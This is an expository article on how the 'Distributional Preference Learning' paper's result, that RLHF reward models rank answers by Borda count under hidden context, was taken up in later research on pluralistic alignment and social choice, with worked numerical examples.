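# Reception and influence of Anand Siththaranjan's hidden context paper on pluralistic alignment

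## What the paper showed about hidden context and Borda count

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgement. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices, uses them to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model gives each answer a single score, however much the annotators disagreed. Dissatisfaction with that single score motivates pluralistic alignment, the branch of AI alignment research that tries to serve people with differing values instead of one averaged preference.

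In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when annotators disagree for reasons the reward model has no access to, the model's single score ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. They also proved that no method can always recover people's average utility from these annotators' comparisons, and they proposed a reward model that keeps track of the disagreement.

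Anand Siththaranjan and Cassidy Laidlaw, both then at the University of California, Berkeley, contributed equally to the paper. The third author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Siththaranjan spent the summer of 2022 working with him on the limits of reward learning from human feedback, and has since moved to a doctorate in economics at Stanford. The paper itself draws on economics through social choice theory, the study of rules that combine many people's preferences into one decision. The three first presented the work at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on socially responsible language modelling, under the title *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, with an abstract almost identical to the final one. They posted the full paper online on 13 December 2023, revised it the following April, and presented it at ICLR 2024, a leading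 machine-learning conference.

### What the standard model leaves out

To turn choices into scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write u(a) for the utility of answer a, meaning how good the answer is to the annotator. The chance that the annotator picks a over b is then

exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

The probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their utilities. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 95% for a gap of 3. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores s(a) that make the observed choices most likely, with a small penalty on large scores. Without the penalty, the score of an answer that won every comparison would grow without limit.

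Under the Bradley-Terry model, noise is the only explanation for inconsistent choices. If 60% of comparisons favour a over b, that would then mean a is slightly better and annotators sometimes make mistakes. But the same 60% would result if six in ten annotators firmly preferred a and the other four just as firmly preferred b.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the source of such a split hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. They write utility as u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is the hidden context, which varies from one comparison to the next. The annotator picks the answer with the higher utility, and a tie counts as half a win for each side, so all the randomness in the data comes from z. The share of comparisons that a wins against b, written p(a, b), is the probability of a z for which a has the higher utility,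 plus half the probability of a tie.

Hidden context covers four familiar problems. The annotator may have information that the model lacks, such as the date (partial observability). The developer may have pooled judgements that follow different criteria. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in another, so the criterion becomes a hidden z once a developer merges the parts. Annotators may also want different things, in which case z is the annotator. Finally, a single annotator may be irrational or noisy, in which case z is that person's momentary error about each answer. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry, so ordinary noise is a special case of hidden context.

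This broad definition of hidden context suits the proofs, which need only the probabilities p(a, b). However, it uses the same symbol for a moral disagreement and a lapse of attention. A developer would want to average out the lapses but might want to handle the disagreement quite differently.

In the paper's running example of disagreement, a company builds an assistant to help high school students with college admissions and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, but low-income students lose information they need to see how they can afford college.

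In the paper's example, 80% of users have high incomes. If the grant information is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income one, the average utility of including it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, which favours including it. But four out of five comparisons would favour leaving it out, because high-income students prefer the answer without it.

### Why the scores follow Borda count

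In a Borda count election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below them. For answers, the Borda count BC(a) is the average of p(a, b) over all answers b. It is near 1 for an answer that nearly always wins and near 0 for one that nearly always loses. Theorem 3.1 of the paper shows that s(a) is greater than s(b) exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b). Scores and Borda counts may differ in value, but they rank the answers in the same order, so the answer with the highest score also has the highest Borda count.

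The proof starts from the condition that holds at the best-fitting scores, where the derivative of the loss with respect to every score is zero. Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which is the Bradley-Terry probability for a utility gap of x, and let λ be the strength of the penalty on large scores. The condition for answer a is

λ·s(a) + Σ σ(s(a) − s(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over every answer c other than a. The right-hand side is how often a actually wins, added up over its rivals. Apart from the penalty, the left-hand side is how often a wins according to the fitted model. Fitting therefore matches each answer's total of wins, and it need not match the result of any particular pair.

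Siththaranjan and colleagues finish the proof by contradiction, but the same condition also gives the result directly. Adding 1/2 to both sides, for the comparison of a with itself, makes the right-hand side BC(a) times the number of answers. The left-hand side becomes G(s(a)), where G(x) = λx + Σ σ(x − s(c)) and the sum is now over all the answers. G is the same function for every answer and increases with x, so one answer has a higher Borda count than another exactly when it has a higher score.

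The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs sampled uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The algebra depends most on uniform sampling. If some pairs come up more often than others, each term in the sums carries a weight, G differs from answer to answer, and the last step fails. Real training departs from all three assumptions. In HH-RLHF, each conversation comes with just two candidate answers, so a neural network has to generalise from other conversations to estimate how an answer would compare with those it was never paired with. Theorem 3.1 describes the result of optimising the training objective under ideal conditions, and a real reward model may differ from it.

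### Where Borda count and expected utility part

The obvious alternative to Borda count is expected utility, which is an answer's utility averaged over the hidden context. A developer who could collect numerical utilities from annotators and fit scores to them by least squares would get expected utility. In the Pell Grant example, the two rules disagree because most people prefer the answer with the lower expected utility. Proposition 3.3 shows that the rules can disagree even when majorities prefer the answer with the higher expected utility. Its example has three answers, and z can be read as the annotator.

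| Answer | Utility to 60% of annotators | Utility to 30% | Utility to 10% | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

In every pair, a majority prefers the answer with the higher expected utility: 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. Borda count still ranks B first, because B beats C by 90 to 10 while A beats C by only 60 to 40, and that difference outweighs B's loss to A. Counting each answer's comparison with itself as a half, A scores (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57 and B scores (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60. A reward model that fits these data best will predict that annotators usually pick B over A, although 60% of them pick A. Without C, which only one annotator in ten likes best, A would rank first.

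An answer's noise is the difference between its utility in a given context and its expected utility. Theorem 3.2 shows that Borda count and expected utility rank answers in the same order if the noise is independent across answers and has the same distribution for all of them, plus a mild technical requirement that small differences in noise occur with positive probability. Under these conditions, if one answer has a higher expected utility than another, it does at least as well against every third answer and wins more than half of the direct comparisons between the two. Normal and uniform noise both qualify.

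This result is reassuring about slips of attention but much less so about differing values. A low-income student who wants to read about the Pell Grant probably wants to read about other financial aid too, so the "noise" on those answers is correlated. The noise is also larger on contested answers than on a recipe or a definition.

In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk from the same month, Hadfield-Menell (2023) used an example in which the noise is larger for some answers than for others. The answers are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an answer's utility is the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so its expected utility is still the number itself and the best answer is 1. The Borda count rises to 0.9 just below the answer 0.8, drops to 0.45 there, and rises only to 0.55 at the answer 1. The answer 0.5, with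 a count of 0.6, therefore ranks above the answer 1, which has twice its expected utility. When the team trained a neural network on comparisons of this kind, its scores closely tracked the Borda curve. This is a toy setting, but it shows that the theorem's result can hold with finite data and a real network.

Proposition 3.5 explains the pattern. For a fixed z, let F be the function that turns a utility into a percentile, the share of all answers that have a lower utility under that z, with ties counting half. Borda count is then the average over z of F(u(a, z)), while expected utility is the average of u(a, z) itself, so Borda count replaces each annotator's utilities with ranks before averaging. In the table, A is the top answer for 60% of annotators, at a percentile of 5/6, and the bottom answer for everyone else, at 1/6. The average is 0.57, as before, and it would be the same if A's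 utility to its supporters were 3.1 instead of 10. When utilities are roughly normally distributed, F is S-shaped and flat at both ends, so very high and very low utilities count for less than in a plain average.

Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences harms the low-income students, but whether it is a defect depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that it could be "quite dangerous" to cater to whichever part of the population has the most extreme preferences. Ranks put every annotator on the same scale, while a plain average gives the most influence to the people with the largest numbers and assumes that a utility of 10 means the same thing for everyone. The paper calls expected utility a natural and often desirable way to aggregate preferences, but doesn't argue that it is always the right one.

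### What no reward model can recover

Borda count results from using the Bradley-Terry loss, and a developer could choose another voting rule. In an appendix, Siththaranjan and colleagues ask which rules one can compute from the shares p(a, b) alone. One is Copeland's rule, which scores an answer by the number of rivals it beats by a majority minus the number it loses to. It would put A first in the table above. A developer could therefore train a model to predict the share for every pair and choose one of these rules afterwards.

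Many other voting rules can't be computed from the pairwise shares alone. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pair is tied, as it would be if the rankings were A, B, C and C, B, A. But A has one first place in the second case and none in the first, so a rule that counts first places needs more information than the shares provide. Borda count is the only rule awarding points by position that the shares determine, up to rescaling. Voters can gain under Borda count by misreporting their rankings, and annotators have the same incentive.

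Copeland's rule would not help the Pell Grant students, because any sensible voting rule gives the same answer when there are only two options and a four-to-one majority. The problem is how much each side cares. Theorem 3.4 generalizes this by showing that, for any deterministic algorithm that learns from comparisons with z hidden, there is some situation in which its scores fail to rank the answers by expected utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

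The proof needs only two answers, a and b. Answer a has utility 0 for everyone. In one world, b has utility 3 for half of the annotators and −1 for the other half, so its average is 1 and it is the better answer. In another world, b has utility 1 for half of them and −3 for the rest, so its average is −1 and a is better. Both worlds produce the same data, since half of the comparisons favour b and half favour a. The algorithm must therefore give the same output in both, and that output is wrong in at least one.

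This argument does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model, so a different loss function cannot avoid the problem. Recording z next to each comparison would not help in this example either, because the same half of the annotators picks b in both worlds. The data lack the strength of each preference, which a choice between two answers does not record. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat scores learned from comparisons as expected utilities. They propose detecting the disagreement with distributional preference learning (DPL), in which a reward model outputs a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. A wide spread can alert the developer to hidden context.

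## How writers on pluralism and social choice used the Borda result

Early work on pluralistic alignment took a fairly modest point from the paper. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three meanings of pluralism for a language model. An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or in one combined response. A steerably pluralistic model can answer from a specified perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of political thought. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so if 30% of that population would answer yes, the model answers yes 30% of the time.

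In their case for pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues argue that RLHF fits a model to the "average" human preference and so treats variation between people as noise. They cite the hidden context paper for the point about noise, which it supports because the Bradley-Terry model treats every inconsistent choice as noise. The word "average" is imprecise, because Borda count averages people's rankings, and the paper showed that the result can differ from their average utility.

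The Borda result bears more directly on distributional pluralism. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites it to describe RLHF as a "maximal Borda rule", which always gives the answer with the highest Borda count. This description leaves out the penalty that developers normally add to keep the chatbot close to its starting point. When a population splits 60 to 40, a chatbot that follows the rule gives the same answer every time, so it can't reflect the split.

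### Making aggregation an explicit step

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) made much fuller use of the hidden context paper in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Their position paper grew out of a Berkeley workshop in December 2023, the month the hidden context paper appeared. They cite it as evidence that RLHF relies on unrealistic models of human decision-making, and when they call reward modelling on data from diverse people a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". They also cite it when discussing annotators who misreport their preferences and Borda count's problems with near-identical answers.

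Their proposal, reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF), makes the voting rule an explicit part of training. In the variant with aggregated rankings, several people rank the same answers to a prompt. The developer chooses a voting rule to merge these rankings into a collective one, then trains the reward model on it.

The variant with evaluator features starts from a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer draws a large sample of profiles to represent everyone the system will affect, predicts a rating for each profile, and combines the ratings into one reward. This reward could be the mean rating, or it could give extra weight to the people an answer serves worst.

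Either variant would let a developer avoid Borda count, but they would affect the low-income students in the Pell Grant example differently. Rankings do not record how much anyone cares, so a jury with four high-income members out of five would still rank the grant information low. With evaluator features, a developer who had recorded annotators' incomes could see that the two groups differ and choose a formula accordingly. This would protect poorer students only if someone had recorded income and the model could predict those students' ratings well from what may be few examples.

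### Near-identical answers

Social choice theorists call a voting rule independent of clones if adding a near-copy of one option never changes how the others fare. Conitzer and colleagues point out that Borda count badly fails this test, and that chatbot answers are often similar. The paper's three-answer example shows the effect, with Borda count narrowly ranking B above A. Under Borda count, exact copies tie with their originals.

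| Answers compared | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.567 | 0.600 | 0.033 |
| A, B, C and a copy of C | 0.575 | 0.675 | 0.100 |
| A, B, C and two copies of A | 0.540 | 0.520 | −0.020 |

Adding one copy of C triples B's lead, although no annotator's preferences have changed. For the 30% of annotators who rank the answers B, C, A, the copy falls between B and A, and Borda count treats the larger gap as a stronger preference for B. Adding two copies of A reverses the result, because B is then compared with more answers that most annotators prefer to it.

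In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) used the link with Borda count to prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit for reward models is not robust to approximate clones. They call a training method robust in this sense if adding an answer sufficiently close to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and leaves all other scores nearly unchanged.

Their remedy is to weight answers by how distinctive they are. Each answer becomes a point in a space, for instance through a text embedding, which places similar texts near each other. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison is weighted by the product of its two answers' weights, and the penalty on large scores uses the weights too. The fitted scores then rank answers by a weighted Borda count. A near-copy splits the original's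 share and barely changes the other answers' weights. In the example, C and its copy would share C's old weight, so B's lead would stay at 0.033.

Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. Under the standard method, descriptions about romance scored highest, but adding near-copies to the data put those about art on top. Under the weighted method, the scores hardly changed. The researchers built this case to show the problem, and they note that it does not show how common near-copies are in real data.

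The remedy also makes the result depend on less visible choices. In the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), including Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, observe that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance measure and space of possible answers. In the three-answer example, B leads A only if C's share of the space exceeds a quarter. A different embedding could shrink the share below that and make A the winner, even with the same annotators and judgements.

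### Annotators who misreport

The abstract of the hidden context paper presents the incentive to misreport preferences as a key implication of the Borda result. The body covers it in one sentence, drawn from voting theory, and no experiment tests it on annotators. In the three-answer example, A's supporters rank the answers A, B, C. If enough of them falsely say that they prefer C to B, slightly more than a tenth of all annotators, then B wins fewer than 80% of its comparisons with C, its Borda count falls below A's, and A comes first. C's count is still only about 0.37, so they run little risk of making C win.

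Real annotators see few of the comparisons and rarely know how others will vote, which makes such a plan harder. Conitzer and colleagues agree that ignorance can weaken the incentive to misreport, but warn against relying on it. They also show that the incentive depends on the rule used to combine ratings. Suppose three people rate an answer out of 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the developer takes the mean, the first person can report 0 instead of 3 and lower the result from 5 to 4, which is closer to their honest rating. The median is 6 either way.

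*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) showed that MaxMin-RLHF and Pessimistic Social Welfare, two methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences, are not strategyproof, meaning that an annotator can gain by misreporting. A single strategic annotator can make the policy that Pessimistic Social Welfare learns almost arbitrarily bad. In the example behind this result, one annotator strongly disagrees with all the others and gains a large influence over the policy by pretending to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about. This is a worst case that relies on exaggerating the strength of a preference, whereas the supporters of A needed only to swap two answers.

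Annotators cannot always gain in this way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies a trained model's impact across many queries instead of its ranking of a fixed set of answers. If annotators can misstate only which option they prefer, and not how strongly, RLHF in this setting approaches a strategyproof rule that votes on each issue separately. Under such a rule, a false vote about B and C could not decide between A and B. These results are all mathematical and don't show how often paid annotators have the motive or the information to misreport. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), which cites the hidden context paper, extends the concern from training to evaluations that rank finished models by people's preferences.

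### The case for Borda count

Borda count also has defenders. One argument starts from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions without making one voter a dictator. One condition is that the collective order of two options should depend only on how voters order those two. Borda count violates it because where voters rank a third option can change the order of the first two. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter in a textbook on learning from human preferences, presents a weaker condition that Borda count satisfies, which lets the order of two options also depend on how many options each voter places between them.

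That number can serve as a rough measure of how much a voter cares, but it is misleading in the three-answer example. The annotators who place C between B and A lose 3 units of utility if A wins instead of B. A's supporters, who place nothing between A and B, lose 7 units if B wins.

Halpern and colleagues describe another attraction of Borda count: it favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers with narrower but deeper support. B fits this description well because no annotator ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. The classic complaint about such a rule is that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

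A preference for broad acceptability can fail to protect minorities. Suppose the college assistant could also mention the Pell Grant in a single line. The 80% of students with high incomes rank no mention first, the single line second and a full account last, and the other 20% rank them in the reverse order. No mention wins with a Borda count of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the single line and 0.3 for the full account, even though the single line is a compromise that nobody ranks last.

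### An old identity in a new setting

The equivalence between Bradley-Terry scores and Borda count is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the key condition in the proof, that the fitted model must reproduce each option's average win rate, to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. They all assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. Halpern and colleagues credit a 2009 paper by Lowell Bruce Anderson and three co-authors with the closest earlier statement of the full theorem, and write that Siththaranjan and colleagues "restate it in the RLHF setting". Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) credit both papers in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*.

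Siththaranjan and colleagues wrote that Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal had explored results similar to the equivalence in 2014, without considering hidden context. Their paper added an analysis of what the equivalence means when the people behind the comparisons have different utilities, and in particular when the learned ranking departs from expected utility. The equivalence alone does not show this, because it concerns only how often an option wins. Writers on pluralism worry that the option that wins most often may not do the most good.

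In machine learning, the paper has nonetheless become a standard citation for the equivalence between preference learning and Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting rules and other mechanisms that developers train from data, cites it alongside a paper by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig. The review presents Borda count as the rule that preference learning applies even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. The Stanford chapter uses DPO to teach the link and warns that it may not hold exactly in deployed systems.

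### When training follows another rule

The warning matters because a developer can stop using Borda count without changing the loss function. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects collect several judgements on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, so every share p(a, b) becomes 1 or 0. The fitted scores still rank answers by their total wins, but an answer now wins a comparison when the majority prefers it. This is Copeland's rule, which puts A first in the three-answer example.

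*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the Borda equivalence alongside a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues, who found that when a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF respects majority preferences and ranks first any answer that a majority prefers to each alternative. Borda count doesn't guarantee either property, so the two results must rest on different assumptions about the data.

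Siththaranjan and colleagues had already noted that pairwise shares are enough to compute Copeland's rule. In the same appendix, they proved that pairwise shares are enough to compute a rule exactly when its outcome stays the same whenever two annotators swap some of their comparisons and each still has a consistent ranking. Social choice theorists call such rules C2 rules, after Peter Fishburn's 1977 classification.

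The Borda theorem assumes that any answer can have any score, but a real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that training such a model with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with any of a broad family of similar losses, can violate Pareto optimality, which Borda count always satisfies. The model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

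The counterexample from Ge and colleagues needs only two features. Answers a, b and c have the feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A larger group of annotators prefers a high sum of the two features, so it ranks the answers a, b, c. A smaller group prefers a low first feature, so it ranks them c, b, a. The best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, and a weighted sum can produce that spacing only if the second feature has zero weight. Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each answer. The copy of c is at (−0.01, 0.02), or closer to c if necessary. Both groups prefer it to c because its sum is higher and its first feature is lower. The model ranks it below c because it still gives the first feature a positive weight and the second a weight near zero.

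Majority-vote labels do not solve this problem. Ge and colleagues proved that any rule that uses only majority preferences and must produce a weighted-sum score can violate Pareto optimality. Their alternative builds a ranking from the top down. At each step, it considers the remaining answers that some weighted sum could place next and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. It never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the number of linear feasibility problems this requires grows with the square of the number of answers. The algorithm in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) handles incomplete preferences and majority cycles, and its rankings violate Pareto optimality and majority preferences less often than those of the standard linear fit.

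Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible models, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Their counterexample for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, so its size grows with the degree, and it does not show that a large network would fail on a given dataset. Because large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous, Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result mainly to training on a few written principles, where each principle is treated as a voter. An answer could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

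They also found a way to restore Pareto optimality while keeping the usual kind of loss. Under suitable assumptions, a weighted-sum model satisfies it if the differences between compared answers have equal length and point in all directions equally often. The model can still go against majority preferences, but the result gives developers a reason to choose carefully which answers they ask people to compare.

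## What comparisons without annotator identities cannot reveal

The proof of Theorem 3.4, the hidden context paper's impossibility result, assumes that annotators always pick the answer they prefer. Real annotators are less consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with a mild preference picks the preferred answer a little more than half the time, and a person with a strong one picks it almost always. Enough repeated choices by one person would therefore show how strong that person's preference is. Later work studies how much of this information remains in anonymous comparisons, which do not record who made which choice.

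### Annotators who sometimes err

In Theorem 2.2 of their paper on clones, Procaccia and colleagues proved an impossibility result for Bradley-Terry annotators. Suppose there are two answers, a and b, and a has utility 0 for everyone. In one population, everybody gives b a utility of log 2, about 0.69, and picks it two times in three. In another, half of the annotators value b very highly and nearly always pick it, while the other half give it about −0.69 and pick it one time in three. Answer b again wins about two thirds of its comparisons. If the first half's utility for b rises from 7 to 14, the population's average rises from about 3.2 to 6.7, but the data hardly change. An algorithm's estimate of b's average advantage over a can therefore be wrong by any amount.

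Both populations rank b first, so this proof concerns only the size of b's advantage. But the comparisons can also fail to show which answer has the higher average utility. Suppose 10% of annotators prefer b by 10 and the other 90% prefer a by 0.223. Each answer wins half of the comparisons, although b's average utility is higher by 0.8. If we swap a and b in these preferences, the data stay the same, but a now has the higher average utility.

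*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to any continuous relation between utility gaps and choice probabilities (Proposition 5.1). One of its proofs starts from an arbitrary population, multiplies everyone's utilities by a large number, and adds enough indifferent annotators to restore the original averages. The larger the number, the closer the data come to coin flips. Since this works for every starting population, near-random data are compatible with every ranking, and no algorithm can beat guessing on all of them. The proof fixes the amount of data before adding the indifferent annotators, so it does not by itself rule out success with unlimited data. Another proof in the paper does rule this out for Bradley-Terry annotators, using a population whose comparisons match coin flips exactly.

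### DPO and the choice of alternatives

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implicit score for answer a is β·log(π(a)/π₀(a)), where π(a) and π₀(a) are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give that answer, and β sets how strongly training discourages departures from the starting model. DPO fits these scores with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the algebra behind the Borda theorem also applies to them. Shirali and colleagues show that the higher an answer's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model. An answer with a high count can still be rare if the starting model seldom gave it.

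Their version of the theorem holds whenever both answers in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, even if that distribution isn't uniform. Borda count then means an answer's average win rate against other answers drawn from that distribution, so the developer's choice of distribution affects the ranking even with unlimited data.

In their example, two equally common types of user give three answers utilities of 6, 1 and 4 (type A) and 3, 9 and 4 (type B). The second answer has the highest average, 5, against 4.5 for the first, and beats the first in 50.2% of direct comparisons. But the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second does so only 52% of the time. When the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two are equally common, DPO favors the second. At 4%, it favors the first. Such a small share of third answers can change the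 result because the first two nearly tie when compared directly.

Another example concerns summaries of different lengths. Three user types are equally common, and the developer samples the lengths uniformly.

| Summary | Utility to A | Utility to B | Utility to C | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.502 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |

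A medium summary beats a short one 73% of the time with types A and C and 5% of the time with type B, which averages to 50.3%. It beats a long one 73% of the time with types B and C and 5% of the time with type A, which gives the same average. If a comparison with itself counts as half a win, the medium summary scores (0.5 + 0.503 + 0.503)/3 = 0.502.

Shirali and colleagues call this mediocrity promotion, but the margin is tiny. A developer would need about 100,000 comparisons between medium and short summaries for the lead to reach two standard errors. The fitted score for medium summaries would exceed the others by 0.013, so DPO would barely favor them. More importantly, DPO would miss the real advantage of short and long summaries, which is a third of a unit of utility. If annotators never erred, medium summaries would win two thirds of their comparisons, and their Borda count would lead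 by 0.61 to 0.44.

Shirali and colleagues looked for such cases in real opinions, using surveys by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 participants how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from each group's answers. Borda count ranked the third option first, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice, had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the Borda winner.

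They chose this question as an illustration. Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, some change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). Respondents did not compare options in pairs, so these figures depend on the model that converted their answers into utilities.

### What annotator information adds

The simplest extra information is a second label from the same person on the same pair, which Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) analyze in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. An even split in anonymous data could mean that everyone is unsure, that two camps firmly disagree, or that nobody has a preference and the interface forces a choice. If there are two camps, people chosen at random disagree with each other half the time, but each person gives the same answer twice. In the other two cases, people contradict themselves as often as they disagree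 with each other. The gap between these two rates therefore measures lasting differences between people. Letting people abstain distinguishes being unsure from having no preference.

This result assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given their preferences. Someone who repeats a remembered answer would look like someone with a firm view. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on synthetic data. Repeated labels also add no information when everyone is perfectly consistent, as in the proof of Theorem 3.4.

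For Bradley-Terry annotators, Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to improve DPO. DPO in effect treats an answer's win rate as σ(average utility gap), where σ is the logistic function. The true win rate is the average of σ(gap) over annotators, which differs because σ flattens at both ends. Their first-order correction adds half of σ's second derivative times the variance of the gap. No standard estimator that minimises an average loss can learn this variance from anonymous data. With two labels per person, a model can learn how often the same annotator makes two given choices. The amount by which this exceeds the rate for two different annotators gives an estimate of the variance.

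In a small simulation with 40 possible answers and three user types, plain DPO favoured answers in the middle, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average utility. A stronger correction than the theoretical one worked even better, possibly because the variance estimate is too low when a few people care a great deal. In the earlier population where 10% prefer b by 10, the formula gives a variance of about 0.6, but the true value is 9.4.

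If every user type labels every pair, DPO can recover the policy that maximizes average utility. The method uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of all types choosing a versus all choosing b equal the sum of their utility gaps between a and b, so dividing by the number of types gives the average gap.

The Pell Grant example shows why learning only from unanimous comparisons works and how much data it discards. Suppose one low-income student values the grant information at 10 and four high-income students value it at −1. All five pick the answer with the grant in 0.52% of cases and the answer without it in 0.0013%. The ratio is about 403, and its natural logarithm is 6. Dividing 6 by the number of students gives 1.2, which is exactly the expected utility. But the group is unanimous only about once in 190 comparisons, and almost always because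 all four high-income students happened to pick the answer they like less. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison with disagreement.

They tested this loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, on HH-RLHF conversations with three simulated user types who preferred long, short and mid-length text. Agreement with the average utility rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO, compared with training on one label from a random type. But the researchers redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the experiment kept every pair and did not measure the effect of discarding data. As a less wasteful alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and using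 them to relabel the data for DPO.

### Choosing among three answers

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) ask when one anonymous choice per person can reveal the distribution of preferences in a population. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as relevance and style, with weights that vary between people. If half of the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite, the population splits evenly on every comparison between two answers, however strong the preferences are.

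Three-way choices can distinguish these populations. Suppose the answers differ in one feature, with values −1, 0 and 1, and half of the annotators give it a weight of 3 while the rest give it −3. Each group usually picks its own extreme, so the middle answer gets about 5% of the choices. If nobody cared about the feature, the middle answer would get 33%. In both cases, annotators comparing any two of the answers would split 50–50.

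The general result comes from a 2012 theorem about consumer choice by Fox and colleagues. Given unlimited annotators and enough variety in the answers, one choice among three options from each annotator is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, and therefore the average. Chidambaram and colleagues report that three-way data performed better in their experiments. The theorem relies on the assumed pattern of errors. If annotators always picked their favourite, three-way choices would reveal more about their rankings but still nothing about how much they cared, and Theorem 3.4 would apply again.

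### Whose utility a single model should maximise

Even full knowledge of each group's preferences would not settle how to combine them. Shirali and colleagues argue that only a weighted average of utilities gives a well-defined target. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to all of one person's utilities does not change that person's choices. A rule for combining utilities should therefore rank answers the same way whatever constants are added, and under mild conditions only weighted sums do so (Proposition 3.1).

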